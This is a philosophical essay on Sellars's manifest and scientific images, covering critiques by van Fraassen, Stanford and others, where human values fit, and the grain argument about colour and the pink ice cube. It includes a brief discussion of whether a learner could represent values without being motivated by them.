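# Sellars's manifest and scientific images, and where human values fit

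## The two images and the question they raise about values

The manifest image and the scientific image are two conceptions of human beings and their place in the world. In the manifest image, the world consists of persons, animals, plants and perceptible things such as rivers and stones. In the scientific image, it consists of whatever the sciences posit to explain what people perceive, such as particles and fields. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced both terms and regarded the clash between the two images as the major problem facing the philosophy of his time.

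Sellars (1912–89) taught at Iowa, Minnesota and Yale, then at the University of Pittsburgh from 1963 until his death. He wanted a philosophy that would take science as its guide to what exists and still "save the appearances", a phrase of his quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*.

Sellars presented the two images in a pair of public lectures at Pittsburgh on 7 and 8 December 1960, while he was still a professor at Yale. Szubka (2019), in *Wilfrid Sellars and the Two Images of the World*, cites a letter in which the Pittsburgh philosopher Adolf Grünbaum told him to expect about 400 people, not all of them familiar with philosophy. The lectures became an essay, *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), which opens by defining philosophy as the attempt to understand how things, in the broadest sense, hang together. Sellars includes duties among these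 things, along with numbers and cabbages. The philosopher has to see how the areas that specialists study fit together, and Sellars thought this harder than it sounds because the modern philosopher starts with two pictures of the whole, each of which purports to be complete.

### What Sellars meant by an image

Sellars chose the word "image" for its ambiguity. A tree's shadow on a wall is an image of the tree, and it exists as surely as the tree does, though it depends on the tree. An image can also be something imagined, which may or may not exist. Someone who imagines a dancer in the next room may turn out to be right. Sellars wanted both senses. The two images exist as public conceptions that shape how people think, but he left open at the start how much of what people conceive in them exists in the world. He added that "conceive" is more accurate than "imagine", since people can conceive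 of much that they cannot picture.

Both images are also idealisations, roughly as a frictionless body or an ideal gas is. Sellars separates them to show what pulls philosophical thought in one direction or the other. Nobody thinks wholly within either image, so it is no objection that real inquirers mix the two. Sellars himself says that a science restricted to one of the two methods would be a fiction, though a useful one. Later critics have doubted whether he divided the images in the right place.

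### The manifest image and the wind that blew down a house

The manifest image is the framework in which human beings first became aware of themselves as human beings in a world. It is a refined version of what Sellars calls the "original" image, an older framework in which every object was a person.

Part of the refinement is empirical. People use induction and statistics to add items to their inventory of the world, remove others, and correct their beliefs about which things go together. The rest is categorial, meaning it changes the basic kinds of object people recognise. Sellars stipulates that nobody working within the manifest image posits imperceptible things to explain how perceptible things behave. The manifest image therefore includes the observation that litmus paper turns red in acid, but not the explanation that relates the paper's chemical composition to how it absorbs and emits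 electromagnetic radiation.

The categorial refinement consisted mainly in gradually stripping personal traits from everything except persons. In the original image, if the wind blew down a house, it might have decided to do so for some purpose, and someone might have persuaded it not to. Or it might have acted thoughtlessly or inadvertently, in which case a suitable protest could have made it realize the enormity of what it was about to do. Later, people stopped thinking that the wind made plans. They thought it acted from habit when it was regular and from impulse when it was not, like a person who never stops to think. Sellars calls such things "truncated persons". Eventually people stopped thinking that the wind had any awareness of its actions or circumstances, and "the wind blew down the house" took on its present meaning.

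Sellars thinks that when people stopped thinking of trees as persons, they changed their concept of a tree and did not merely give up a superstitious belief about trees. In the original image, being a tree was a way of being a person, much as being a triangle is a way of being a plane figure. By contrast, someone who uses a brick as a doorstop thinks of one object under two headings and can drop "doorstop" without changing the concept of a brick.

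On this account, things are what remains of persons after most of their capacities have gone, rather than persons being things with remarkable extra capacities. Willem deVries, a philosopher who has written widely on Sellars, points out in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images* (2012) that traditional thought follows the same direction. A person ordinarily becomes a mere thing by losing capacities, as in death, whereas turning a mere thing into a person traditionally took supernatural help.

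The notion of a cause shows traces of the same history. In the original image, one person causes another to do something they would not otherwise have done, and most of what people do has no cause in this sense, even when it is predictable. People then applied the notion to inanimate things, leaving out the plans and purposes, so that one billiard ball causes another to change course. But nobody who distinguishes causation from predictability asks what caused a ball on a smooth table to keep rolling in a straight line.

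Sellars offers no anthropological evidence for this sequence and calls it only "quasi-historical". Even if it is wrong about early human thought, his main point would mostly stand, because it concerns the framework people use today. Persons are the primary objects in that framework, and people describe everything else with a reduced version of the vocabulary they use for each other.

### The scientific image as a rival

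The scientific image comes from the one method that Sellars excludes from the manifest image, which is positing imperceptible objects and events to explain correlations among perceptible things. Strictly, there are many such images. The theoretical physicist describes a human being as a swirl of particles, forces and fields, while the biochemist, the physiologist and the student of behaviour each have their own account. "The" scientific image is the account that would result if researchers integrated all of these. Because it is unfinished, Sellars regards it as even more of an idealisation than the manifest image.

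Scientists need the manifest image to build the scientific one, because they check what they posit against dials, samples and coloured strips of paper that anyone present can see. For Sellars, this dependence concerns how people construct and test theories, and it does not settle what exists if the theories are true. He therefore rejects the inference that the everyday world must be more fundamental and that a world of particles without tables and people would be absurd. He sees the two images as rivals, even though the scientific one grew out of the manifest one. In his view, the finished scientific image could be the whole truth, and by its standards the manifest image is a useful but inadequate likeness of how things are.

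Defenders of the manifest image reply that scientists who reject it reject their own foundation. Sellars offers a partial answer. He suggests that the everyday framework works well because manifest objects are similar enough in structure to their scientific counterparts, so science can explain why everyday thought succeeds. A defender could try the reverse, explaining the success of science from within the manifest image. Sellars calls this symmetry illusory but leaves the argument to another essay, so the 1962 text alone doesn't resolve the dispute.

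There is also a difficulty about the word "complete". Sellars says that the scientific image could be the whole truth about whatever "belongs to the image", and deVries objects that this comes too cheaply if nothing belongs to the image except what scientists already talk about. Leave out morality and meaning, and completeness is easy. deVries proposes a stricter test: a complete framework lets its users describe and explain everything without adding new basic kinds of object or new basic predicates. Persons and the norms they live by are the hard cases for that test. (A norm is a standard by which a thought or action counts as correct or incorrect, right or wrong.)

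### A common mistake about the contrast

Sellars ties the manifest image to conceptual thought, and holds that a creature can think only if it can measure its thoughts by standards of correctness, relevance and evidence. People often take him to be contrasting naive common sense with science, a reading encouraged by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's popular version. As Szubka reports it, Dennett treats the manifest image as a pre-scientific view of the world from an organism's own standpoint, which natural selection has partly shaped around what matters for survival, and which some animals also have. Szubka considers this a misinterpretation, and Sellars's essay supports him, since meeting those standards takes a good deal more than seeing the world in terms of food and predators.

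Sellars also calls the manifest image disciplined, critical and "in an appropriate sense, itself a scientific image". His best example is a psychologist who talks freely of sensations, feelings and unconscious thoughts, but accepts claims about them only on the evidence of behaviour. This careful empirical work falls entirely within the manifest image because the psychologist posits nothing beyond the mental states that people already ascribe to one another. The scientific image differs in positing things that people cannot perceive or introspect, rather than only finding correlations among things they can. Sellars admitted that "postulational" or "theoretical" would have been a better name for it than "scientific". In his view, the manifest image still contains most of what people know about themselves as people.

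### The perennial philosophy and the stereoscope

Philosophers who accept the manifest image as the truth about what exists belong to what Sellars calls the perennial philosophy. They think science adds fine detail to a picture that is already correct in outline. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this tradition from Plato and Aristotle to P. F. Strawson and J. L. Austin, two twentieth-century Oxford philosophers, and Sellars also includes the main schools of Continental thought in his own day. Its members all start with a world of persons and perceptible objects and find a place in it for electrons.

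Sellars compares philosophers in the perennial tradition to someone looking through a stereoscope with one eye dominating. A stereoscope shows each eye a slightly different picture of a scene, and the viewer fuses the two into one scene with depth. In the perennial philosophy, the manifest image dominates and the scientific image ends up in the wrong place. Sellars reads Spinoza as making the opposite mistake by taking the scientific account of human beings as true and treating our everyday self-conception as a pattern of explainable errors. Sellars wanted a stereoscopic view, in which a person sees the world through both images at once and neither dominates. He also thought philosophers had to fuse the images whole, rather than fit tables to physics first and then turn to people and psychology separately.

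Sellars wants to fuse the two images, but he gives science final authority in describing and explaining the world. This leaves him with awkward questions about things like the colour of a pink ice cube. The part of the manifest image he most wants to keep is the framework of persons.

### Why the clash matters for values

Sellars thinks that people's conception of themselves is part of what makes them human, so giving it up would change them, whereas giving up the earth-centred system did not change the planets. He argues that to think at all is to hold one's thoughts to standards. These standards relate what a person does think to what anyone ought to think, so they require a group whose members see themselves as answerable to them. The manifest image is the framework in which human beings came to see themselves in this way. Sellars concludes that to the extent that the manifest image does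 not survive the fusion with science, "to that extent man himself would not survive".

This is a conditional claim, and how alarming it is depends on what "survive" means. If the manifest image were false but people kept thinking in its terms, they would presumably remain the kind of being they are now, and Sellars grants that human existence might then be "built around error". The loss would be graver if people stopped thinking in those terms. The organisms would live on, but none of them would count any longer as having reasoned badly or broken a promise. The argument also depends heavily on its first step, and anyone who thinks that a creature can reason without being answerable to standards need not accept the rest.

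Values are at stake because they depend on the manifest image, in which people face ethical as well as logical standards that often conflict with what they want. Regarding someone as a person includes regarding oneself and them as having rights and duties towards each other. On Sellars's provisional account, the scientific image portrays the same human being as a complex physical system, and such a description does not by itself include what the system ought to do. Sellars's solution is to join the intentions people share as members of a community to the scientific image.

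### Representing a value and respecting it

All this assumes someone who grew up with the manifest image and met science later. But a learner, human or machine, could instead model the world mainly in scientific categories, with persons and purposes either derived from those categories or missing. Could such a learner come to represent human values, and if so, would it respect them? A learner represents a value if it has a concept that tracks what people apply the value word to and the reasons they give for doing so, and it respects the value if it lets that value guide its own choices.

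Sellars's essay already contains grounds for keeping the two questions apart. In a note he remarks that people really share a community's intention only if it is reflected, where relevant, in their own intentions, however often they rehearse it. deVries makes a related point about language, that an observer can attribute an intention to someone and use it to explain what that person does without having the intention, but only a person who has it can express it. A visitor could therefore learn exactly which acts a village considers cruel, and why, and still be willing to commit them.

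Research on psychopathy suggests that something like this gap occurs in people. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports the result in its title. A later paper, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, cites that study among the evidence that psychopathy goes with a greater readiness to choose the utilitarian option (the one with the best overall outcome) without a matching shift in what people judge to be right. That paper offers weak moral motivation as one possible explanation, but the finding doesn't settle what causes the gap.

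In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes the same distinction for AI systems. He observes that training on a vast amount of human writing plausibly gives current systems an early grasp of concepts such as honesty, but that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. A system that learned only from the scientific image might not even have the concept.

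## Whether there really are two images

To describe a learner that knows only the scientific image is to assume that such an image exists and that someone could say what belongs to it. Sellars's problem requires four further assumptions. Each image must be definite enough to compare with the other. Everyday thought must not posit imperceptible things, or nothing separates the two images. The sciences must together form one picture. Finally, the images must differ in only one way, so that a single act of fusion would resolve the difference. Critics have attacked each of these assumptions, and the most radical critic concludes that there are no images to fuse.

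### The ice cube and the beer glass

That critic is Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science who was a graduate student at Pittsburgh in Sellars's first years there. Van Fraassen (1999), in *The Manifest Image and the Scientific Image*, begins with one of Sellars's examples, an ice cube made by freezing a pink drink. People call the cube pink all the way through, but if someone crushes it finely enough, each grain looks white or colourless. One can say that the grains are pink together but not singly, or that they did not exist as separate things until someone crushed the cube. Either way, nobody can say how small a piece must be to stop being pink. Any exact figure would be a posit, and Sellars has ruled such posits out of the manifest image.

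Van Fraassen argues that scientific descriptions leave questions open too, even though physicists describe things in exact quantities. His example is a beer glass. Physicists since Galileo have assumed that its shape is a geometric object, and he asks which one. Descartes allowed a point to exist only where someone had constructed two intersecting lines, whereas Pascal thought that a line consisted of infinitely many points. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians could ask whether the function describing the glass is analytic (roughly, so smooth that its behaviour over any short stretch fixes all the rest). Either answer was compatible with Newton's physics, and no experiment bore on the choice. Later, Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann suggested treating two regions as the same if they differ only by a set of points with no length, area or volume. A description that had looked exact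 therefore left open alternatives that nobody had yet conceived. A physicist can pick one, but the choice is arbitrary and later mathematics may reopen it.

Van Fraassen considers two responses. The first is that the world itself is vague, and that some picture could describe it completely and correctly, including its vagueness. The second is that the world is sharp but nobody can represent it sharply, so people go on refining their pictures without end. He rejects both because they assume that the two images exist, which he would rather question.

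Vagueness alone does not justify that step. Nobody can name the moment when day becomes night, but there are still days and nights. The beer glass example weakens the idea that science is superior because it is precise, but van Fraassen himself says that the two images differ in vagueness only by degree and that vagueness is no defect. His case against the images must therefore depend on his other arguments.

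### Whether everyday thought does without posits

Sellars describes the manifest image as the world as it appears to people, as the framework that perennial philosophers set out, and as a framework without imperceptible posits. Van Fraassen says that nothing fits all three descriptions, because perennial philosophers freely posit imperceptible things such as universals and potentialities. Szubka similarly points out that Sellars moves smoothly from common sense to philosophers' elaborations of it, though a person could have good grounds for trusting common sense and much weaker grounds for trusting Plato. Szubka also distinguishes Sellars's account of how people came to have the manifest image from his account of what kinds of things it contains. The two accounts need not describe the same framework, since creatures with a different history might have arrived at a framework containing the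 same kinds of things.

Ordinary people also posit things. Van Fraassen thinks everyday thinking relies largely on superstition, by which he means turning an analogy or metaphor into a thing and using it to explain what happens. He mentions UFOs and miraculous herbal cures. He thinks scientists do much the same, but under stricter control.

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars describes the pre-philosophical idea of a spirit as that of a ghostly person who inhabits the flesh-and-blood one, and he counts this as a development within the framework of persons. The example is awkward for him, because people who blame an unseen spirit for someone's ravings have posited something imperceptible to explain behaviour they can see. He can exclude the spirit from the manifest image by stipulation, but the more he excludes in this way, the less that image resembles any framework people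 have lived in.

Mauro Dorato (2023), in *On Sellars' Attempt to Build a Synoptic Image of the World*, also complains of multiple and unclear definitions. He objects in particular to the claim that human beings acquired conceptual thought in a sudden jump, which is hard to reconcile with gradual evolution. A chimpanzee who sees a younger male confronting him, for example, might have some weak justification for believing that he faces a challenge. This objection does Sellars less harm than the complaint about definitions. Sellars says that the jump is irreducible as it appears in the manifest image but reducible, in a sense he thinks needs careful analysis, in the scientific one. Dorato also concedes that knowledge involves reasons, so there could be a real difference between creatures that have reasons and those that do not, even if our ancestors came to have them gradually.

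Van Fraassen's boldest argument is that Sellars's two images have no place in either the manifest image or physics. A world-picture is something a philosopher posits to account for how people think, so by Sellars's rule it cannot belong to the manifest image, and physics does not include it either. Sellars must then be describing the images from a standpoint outside both, which by his own account does not exist. He has a partial answer, because he told his audience that the images are as much a part of the world as the Constitution of the United States. People can quote a constitution and argue about its meaning, and nobody regards it as an imperceptible posit. But the manifest image has no agreed text, only descriptions by philosophers, and van Fraassen's objection is that those philosophers are positing it.

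### Whether the sciences make one picture

Van Fraassen thinks Galileo was only imposing good discipline when he restricted physics to a short list of measurable qualities, though philosophers often treat that restriction as the birth of a picture of the world without colours, feelings or aims. Earlier scholars had multiplied properties without limit, and a short list forced theorists to explain more with fewer properties. Scientists lengthened the list when it proved too short. Descartes, for example, hoped to predict motion from spatial and temporal quantities alone, but Newton had to add dynamic ones. Physicists want a list of quantities whose present values let them predict later values, and such a list can omit most of what there is to say about the world. The claim that science is complete therefore comes from philosophers. They make it only about a finished science that nobody can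 yet describe, so van Fraassen argues that nobody knows what it means.

Dorato approaches the same premise through method. Physicists can often state strict laws, but biologists explain things by describing mechanisms, and social scientists rely on regularities with many exceptions. Karl Popper and the Bayesians disagree even about what evidence is for. Popper told scientists to propose bold, improbable theories and try to refute them, whereas Bayesians look for the theories that the evidence makes most probable. Dorato thinks the sciences all aim for beliefs that evidence, explanatory power and accurate experiments can justify, but share no single method of reaching them.

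Sellars can accept all of this, because the unity he has in mind is a unity of objects. Biochemists and physicists use different instruments and procedures, yet a biochemist's compounds could still be patterns of a physicist's particles. Carlo Gabbani (2012), in *Between Two Images?*, points out that Sellars is assuming a principle here, which he accepts without argument in the 1962 essay. The principle is that a group of particles can have no property that does not reduce to the properties and relations of its members. Anyone who doubts it has little reason to expect a single picture. Gabbani suggests a weaker unity, in which the sciences form a family of pictures, all called scientific because they share a way of forming and testing claims. Even one theory may not yield one picture. Gabbani quotes Lawrence Sklar on how radically interpreters of the fundamental theories in physics disagree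 about what kind of world those theories describe.

### Several contrasts under one name

Kyle Stanford (2012), in *The Eyes Don't Have It*, grants that there are real puzzles about how science fits with everyday thought, but denies that there is just one. He argues that Sellars moves between several contrasts as if they were one. The table lists each contrast with a case that another contrast would put on the opposite side.

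| What differs | Manifest side | Scientific side | A case that crosses over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Finding correlations | Positing things to explain correlations | A computer search of sales records may find only correlations, but the technique is recent science |
| Objects | Perceptible | Imperceptible | Scientists posit dinosaurs, which any human alive at the time could have seen |
| Standpoint | From a particular place, often first-personal | Abstract and impersonal | A star chart is impersonal but can show only visible stars |
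| Origin | Refined from people's earliest view of themselves | Dating from the rise of modern science | Greek atomists posited imperceptible atoms some two thousand years earlier |

Relating a first-person view to an impersonal one is a different problem from relating correlations to hidden causes. If these contrasts lined up, solving one problem might solve the rest. But someone could explain exactly how molecules produce the pressure of a gas without explaining how a body on an operating table relates to the patient's own view of the operation.

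Stanford blames a change of metaphor in Sellars's essay for the expectation that a single relation connects science and everyday life. Sellars opens by saying that success in philosophy would mean knowing one's way around among things as different as numbers, duties and finger snaps, but within a few pages he describes fusing two pictures into a stereoscopic view. In a stereoscope, every part of one picture relates to its partner in the other in the same way. A traveller doesn't need such a uniform relation to get around. In Stanford's examples, travellers follow a coastline by boat, follow running water downhill, or keep a distant landmark in view to hold a course. They can know why each technique works and when to use it without combining them into one map.

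The same goes for belief in what scientists posit. Sellars considers instrumentalism, the view that scientific posits are tools for prediction and describe nothing real, but only for all posits at once. Stanford sees no reason why we must believe in all of them or none. Engineers use Newtonian gravitational forces as a convenient device without believing that Newton's theory is strictly true, but they do believe that continental plates are real.

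This seems right about posits, but know-how does not remove conflicts. If a coastline and a landmark indicate different courses, a sailor has to find out which to trust, and knowing how each technique works may not be enough to decide. Sellars also says that the reflective know-how he wants presupposes knowing a great many truths, so he never meant it to replace an account of what there is. Stanford's stronger point is that such conflicts arise in particular places and that there is no reason to expect one solution for all of them.

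### Microbes, markets and beliefs

A paramecium is a single-celled organism that lives in pond water. Someone without a microscope might only posit it, but a school pupil with one can watch it swim. If looking through a lens counts as perceiving, the paramecium has moved from the scientific image to the manifest one without changing. If it does not, people who wear glasses perceive less than they think. Stanford adds that scientists need theories to say where perception stops. By their account, people can see Cherenkov radiation, the blue glow in the water around some reactor cores, but cannot perceive neutrinos. The boundary of the manifest image therefore depends partly on the scientific one. Sellars could accept a boundary that moves, but its position would then depend on our instruments as well as on the nature of things.

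Economics is hard to divide between the two images because all of it concerns persons. An economist who reports that sales fall when prices rise is describing a correlation between things anyone can observe. A colleague who explains the fall by assigning each buyer a hidden ranking of preferences is positing something unobservable, which by Sellars's test belongs to the scientific image. Yet both economists are describing people who want things, make bargains and owe money. Stanford lists a cabbage's role in an economy among its scientific aspects and its use as a doorstop among its manifest ones, though both depend on what people do with cabbages.

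Belief is the case that matters most for values. People explain each other's behaviour by beliefs they cannot see, which looks like positing imperceptible things. Gabbani notes that philosophers often count Sellars among the forerunners of the idea that everyday psychology is a kind of theory. If it is, the manifest image contains posits in its central part, the account of persons. Sellars can reply that people are directly aware of many of their own beliefs. This covers many cases, but a modern psychologist may posit a belief that the subject never notices and would deny having. Such a posit belongs to the scientific image by its method, but its vocabulary of belief, evidence and error comes from everyday talk about persons.

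### How far the idealisation protects Sellars

Sellars anticipated some of this when he described both images as idealizations, like a frictionless body. He also said that philosophers face two pictures only "in principle" and many in fact. He argued against the idea that philosophers only bring an existing picture into focus, and called the unity of the whole "a task rather than an initial datum".

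The comparison with a frictionless body only partly defends Sellars. Physicists can justify ignoring friction because they know how to add it back and can say how a real surface will differ from the ideal one. Stanford's contrasts raise a difficulty for this defence. A physicist who treated friction, air resistance and the slope of the floor as one quantity could not add them back separately, and Sellars has the same problem if "manifest" means perceptible at one point in an argument and first-personal at another. The two images remain useful for comparing Spinoza with Aristotle, or for explaining why physics once seemed to threaten people's view of themselves. They are less reliable for deciding whether beliefs, prices or duties belong to one image or the other.

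### Values among many partial pictures

If there are many partial pictures, there is one less reason to worry about values. The clash looked serious because a complete account of human beings seemed to have no place for duties. If physics isn't meant to be complete, the absence of cruelty from it need be no more alarming than the absence of the word "here" from a star chart. Van Fraassen takes roughly this view. Someone who gives his mother roses has also given her pieces of plants, but would hardly describe the gift that way, because everyday descriptions reflect people's purposes. Scientists at work also name their equipment by what it is for. Physicists leave such purposes out of their theories, but van Fraassen denies that this confines values to a rival picture.

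He also thinks that people can repair conflicts between theory and ordinary talk one at a time. If the first radio patent had defined a radio by waves in the aether, a medium that physicists later stopped believing in, nothing would fit that definition. People would still have gone on calling the same objects radios without trouble. It is harder to see how such a repair would work if scientists found that nobody ever acts for a reason. People could keep the word "promise" but find that making one had lost much of its point.

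Another difficulty arises however many images there are. Someone could combine the physiology of pain, the psychology of fear and the economics of debt into one account of what happens to people and what they do, and that account would not by itself commit anyone to sparing a debtor. Gabbani doubts that describing persons can be so cleanly separated from evaluating them, and Dorato observes that scientists themselves rely on standards such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity when they choose between theories. Science therefore involves norms, although a duty to weigh evidence is very different from a duty to keep a promise.

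If a learner models the world mainly in scientific terms, how easily it can represent human concerns depends heavily on which sciences it has. With only physics and chemistry, it would have to construct the idea of a person from particles and reactions. If it also has economics and psychology, it already represents people who want things, owe money and believe what others tell them, so it needs to add much less to represent a broken promise.

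## Colours and the pink ice cube

Kyle Stanford expected science and everyday thought to conflict in particular places, and colour is one of them. People see a pink ice cube where physicists describe particles that have no colour. Sellars called sensations "stumbling blocks" for anyone who wants to accept the scientific image as real, and he thought overcoming them might require a change in physics itself.

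### Three ways to relate a table to its particles

In the 1920s the British astronomer Arthur Eddington described himself as sitting down to write at two tables. One was the familiar table, solid and coloured. The other was the physicist's table, which was mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about in it. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars lists three ways in which such a pair could be related:

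1. The everyday object is identical with the system of particles, in the simple sense in which a forest is identical with a number of trees.
2. Only the everyday object really exists, and particles are an abstract or symbolic way of representing it.
3. The everyday object is the way a system of particles appears to human minds.

Sellars takes seriously but rejects the second option, a form of instrumentalism that treats particles as a tool, like the little wheel people roll across a map to measure distances. He believes in particles because they explain where everyday generalisations fail as well as where they succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the simple law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law works well in most conditions but fails in extreme ones, and the theory of molecules explains both.

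Most people who have studied some science would naturally choose the first option. Systems often have properties that their parts lack, so this option looks harmless, but Sellars uses the ice cube to argue that colour cannot be one of these properties.

### The argument from the ice cube

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ice cube presents itself as pink through and through, so that every region of it, however small, is pink.
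2. If an object is strictly a system of parts, then every property of the object consists in the qualities of its parts and the relations between them.
3. Particles are colourless, and no arrangement of colourless particles amounts to being pink in this way.
4. Therefore the pink ice cube is not identical with a system of particles.

Sellars calls the feature in the first premise "ultimate homogeneity". A cube with pink and white stripes would also have it, because each of its regions would still have some colour. Commentators call this the grain argument because matter as physicists describe it has a grain, meaning that someone who keeps dividing it eventually reaches parts that are unlike the whole.

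A ladder satisfies the second premise easily. None of its rungs or side pieces is a ladder, but their shapes and sizes and the way they are joined determine whether the whole is one. Pink seems different, because a complete list of the positions and charges of all the particles in the cube could apparently include nothing that amounts to being pink.

As Gabbani noted, Sellars accepts the second premise without argument, though he grants that it needs a defence. He offers little support for the third beyond saying that the alternative does not seem plausible. The argument is therefore more a challenge than a proof, and anyone who favours the first option can ask for the missing support.

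If the argument works, the third option remains, but it faces an objection that Sellars traces to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. The objection is that people know there are tables and ice cubes, and having colours is part of the idea of such things, so coloured things exist. Sellars agrees that, within everyday thought, calling a visible object colourless would be as absurd as saying that a triangle has no shape. But he is asking whether the whole framework of everyday thought should be accepted as an account of what exists, not denying a belief within it, such as the belief that a particular cube is pink. Moore's reasoning takes the framework for granted. The framework's reliability in daily life doesn't settle the question either, since, as Sellars points out, a mathematical theory can contain a contradiction that never shows up in routine calculations.

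### From the ice cube to the brain

Descartes and other interpreters of the new physics took colour out of physical objects and put it in the mind of the perceiver. This move has some appeal apart from the physics. A white wall can look red under red light, and people can hallucinate red things when nothing red is there, so the red they seem to see must come from something other than a red object. *Perception naturalised* (2017) defends Sellars's version of this move, which depends on a causal analysis of perception.

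Sellars presented the move as a myth about a genius called Jones, who explains such experiences by crediting people with inner states called sense impressions. Landy (2019), in *Sellars’s Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes*, stresses that Jones changes his mind about what kind of thing the pink people already knew about is, rather than adding a new item to the world. Landy compares this with learning that elephants are not among the basic constituents of the universe. Someone who comes to think of an elephant as atoms arranged elephant-wise still believes in the elephant's shape but changes their view of what has it. In the same way, Jones comes to think of pink as a state of the person looking at the cube rather than a feature of the cube, but it is still pink and, Sellars thinks, pink through and through.

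When scientists turn to the perceiver, Eddington's problem about the table returns as a problem about the sensation of the table. If a person is also a system of particles, then a state of that person is a state of colourless particles. Sellars restates the problem for nerves. A region of pink consists of smaller regions of pink, and so on without end, but dividing a group of neurons soon leaves single neurons, which aren't groups of neurons.

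Sellars imagines Descartes protesting that if sensation is nothing but particles interacting in the brain, then colour has no place left in the world, and it becomes unintelligible that things could even appear coloured. Either neuroscience is incomplete, and scientists would have to add "sense fields" that really are homogeneous and somehow affect the visual cortex, or it is complete, and pink does not exist anywhere in space and time. Sellars is unhappy with both options. The first looks like a dualism of matter and consciousness, and it conflicts with the idea that the scientific image is a closed system of explanation. The second removes what was supposed to explain why ice cubes look pink.

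### Colour in a future physics

Sellars's solution depends on a change in physics. He notes that the problem arises only if the ultimate constituents of the world are particles. Physicists might come to treat particles as singularities, or special points, in a continuous space-time. People could then divide lifeless matter into particles without losing anything significant, but dividing a working brain that way would leave out its sensory qualities. These would be a further dimension of natural processes, one that occurs only where those processes are complex enough.

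*The concept of emergence* (Meehl and Sellars, 1956) had already distinguished two senses of "physical" that make this proposal more exact. Something is physical1 if it belongs to the network of space and time, and physical2 if it can be defined using only the basic terms needed to describe completely the actual states of the universe before life appeared. A chemical bond is physical in both senses, while a soul outside space and time would be physical in neither. Sellars holds that a sensation of pink is physical1 but not physical2, because it happens in space and time, in living organisms, but can't be defined in the terms that were sufficient for a lifeless universe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he is a physicalist about colour because he expects physicists to add it to their list of basic terms, not reduce it to the terms they have.

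In his Carus Lectures of 1977, Sellars went further and proposed that everything consists of "absolute processes", which are not changes in an underlying object, somewhat as "it is raining" reports an event without naming a thing that rains. Particles and colour sensations would both be manifestations of such processes. Landy reconstructs the case for this as an argument by elimination. The rival views that accept colour states attach them to a physical system in which every event already has a sufficient cause, so the colours have no effects. Sellars thinks that colours without effects explain nothing. His sensory processes, which he calls sensa, therefore interact with the other processes in the nervous system.

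This is a heavy commitment. If sensa affect what neurons do, then neurons should sometimes behave in ways that the physics of lifeless matter does not predict, and neuroscientists have found no sign of that. If sensa make no difference, they are as idle as the colour states that Sellars rejected. A continuous physics would remove one obstacle to finding pink in nature, but physicists would still have to add the pink. They already describe particles as disturbances in fields, and a perfectly smooth field is no more pink than a particle is. *Sellars without homogeneity* (2000) understandably calls this the most puzzling plank in Sellars's philosophy.

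### Whether pink looks uniform

Most critics try to stop the argument well before it reaches physics. Landy collects several of their objections, beginning with one by C. A. Hooker, who says that when he examines his own concepts he finds no idea of a simple, homogeneous colour, only a lack of knowledge about colour's true nature. Hooker suspects that people slide from "I do not experience this as complex" to "I experience this as not complex". The first is true of the ice cube, but it does not imply the second, which is the claim that would support Sellars.

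James McGilvray makes a related point about grammar. A fresh avocado is fresh, but a freshly painted bench need not be. Perhaps a sensation is "homogeneously red" in the way the bench is "freshly painted", which would not require anything to be homogeneous. For example, colourless particles might move in some uniform manner.

The best reply to Hooker comes from David Rosenthal, who goes on to reject Sellars's conclusion. Suppose someone wants to check whether part of a red triangle is coloured. To pick out the part, they have to see or imagine a boundary around it, and a visible boundary requires a contrast of colour. So any part they pick out will be coloured, and so will any part of that part. Sense impressions inherit this feature because people conceive of them on the model of coloured surfaces. Landy thinks this also answers Hooker's other objection, that colour might have been homogeneous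 in the original concept but need not remain so after Jones's revision.

The reply shows that any part a person can pick out by sight will look coloured, but not that every part is coloured. Rosenthal himself says that a visible surface always has parts too small to see, so it can look homogeneous without being homogeneous. Landy answers him with Kant, who held that finer senses could perceive the things too small for ours, and that we must represent those things as perceptible. But in the general form that Landy gives it, Kant's argument requires only that each part have some quality, such as resistance to pressure, and not that the smallest parts of an ice cube be pink.

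### Whether wholes must reduce to their parts

The second premise is false as it stands. An ice cube may belong to a hotel and cost ten cents, and neither fact consists in the qualities of its molecules and the relations between them. Sellars would presumably reply that he meant only the properties an object has in itself. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens his argument, because the argument would then apply only if pink is a property of that kind.

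A bolder critic could say that some properties of a whole are new. Pink appears when enough particles come together in the right way, and no account of the particles and their relations explains what pink is. Sellars's own sensory processes are also new in one sense, since they arise only with living things, but he takes them to be basic ingredients of nature rather than properties of groups of particles. He objects that, on the critic's view, colour would have no effect on what happens. If the particles already determine everything the brain does, people would call the ice cube pink whether or not any pink had appeared. The objection is strong, but it applies equally to Sellars unless he is right that particles do not determine everything the brain does.

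### Colours as physical or relational properties

Many philosophers hold that the ice cube really is pink and that its colour is a physical property. For an opaque surface, they usually identify colour with reflectance, the share of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength. For ice, they would also have to include the light that passes through. On this account, being pink is much like being a ladder, because both depend on how matter is arranged. But surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly alike in daylight. They share an effect on human eyes, and a physicist who knew nothing about human eyes would have no reason to group them together.

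That suggests a relational account, on which to be pink is to be disposed to look pink to ordinary viewers in ordinary light. It explains why the grouping follows human eyesight, and it allows the cube to stay pink in a dark freezer. Some philosophers give a similar account of values. But the account of colour uses "look pink" to explain "pink", and Sellars can ask what is going on in a viewer to whom something looks pink. Both accounts are sensible as accounts of the cube, but neither answers the question about the sensation.

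For Sellars, that question is about the difference between seeing and thinking. A person who is told that there is a pink ice cube in the next room may believe exactly what a person looking at it believes. But for the person looking, he says, something pink is "somehow" present other than as something believed in. Landy argues that Sellars's confidence that pink exists depends on this contrast. Few people would deny the contrast, but it has other explanations. Daniel Dennett attributes it to the different causes of the two beliefs. Philosophers called disjunctivists say that a person who really sees the cube stands in a relation to it that someone merely thinking about it, or hallucinating it, does not.

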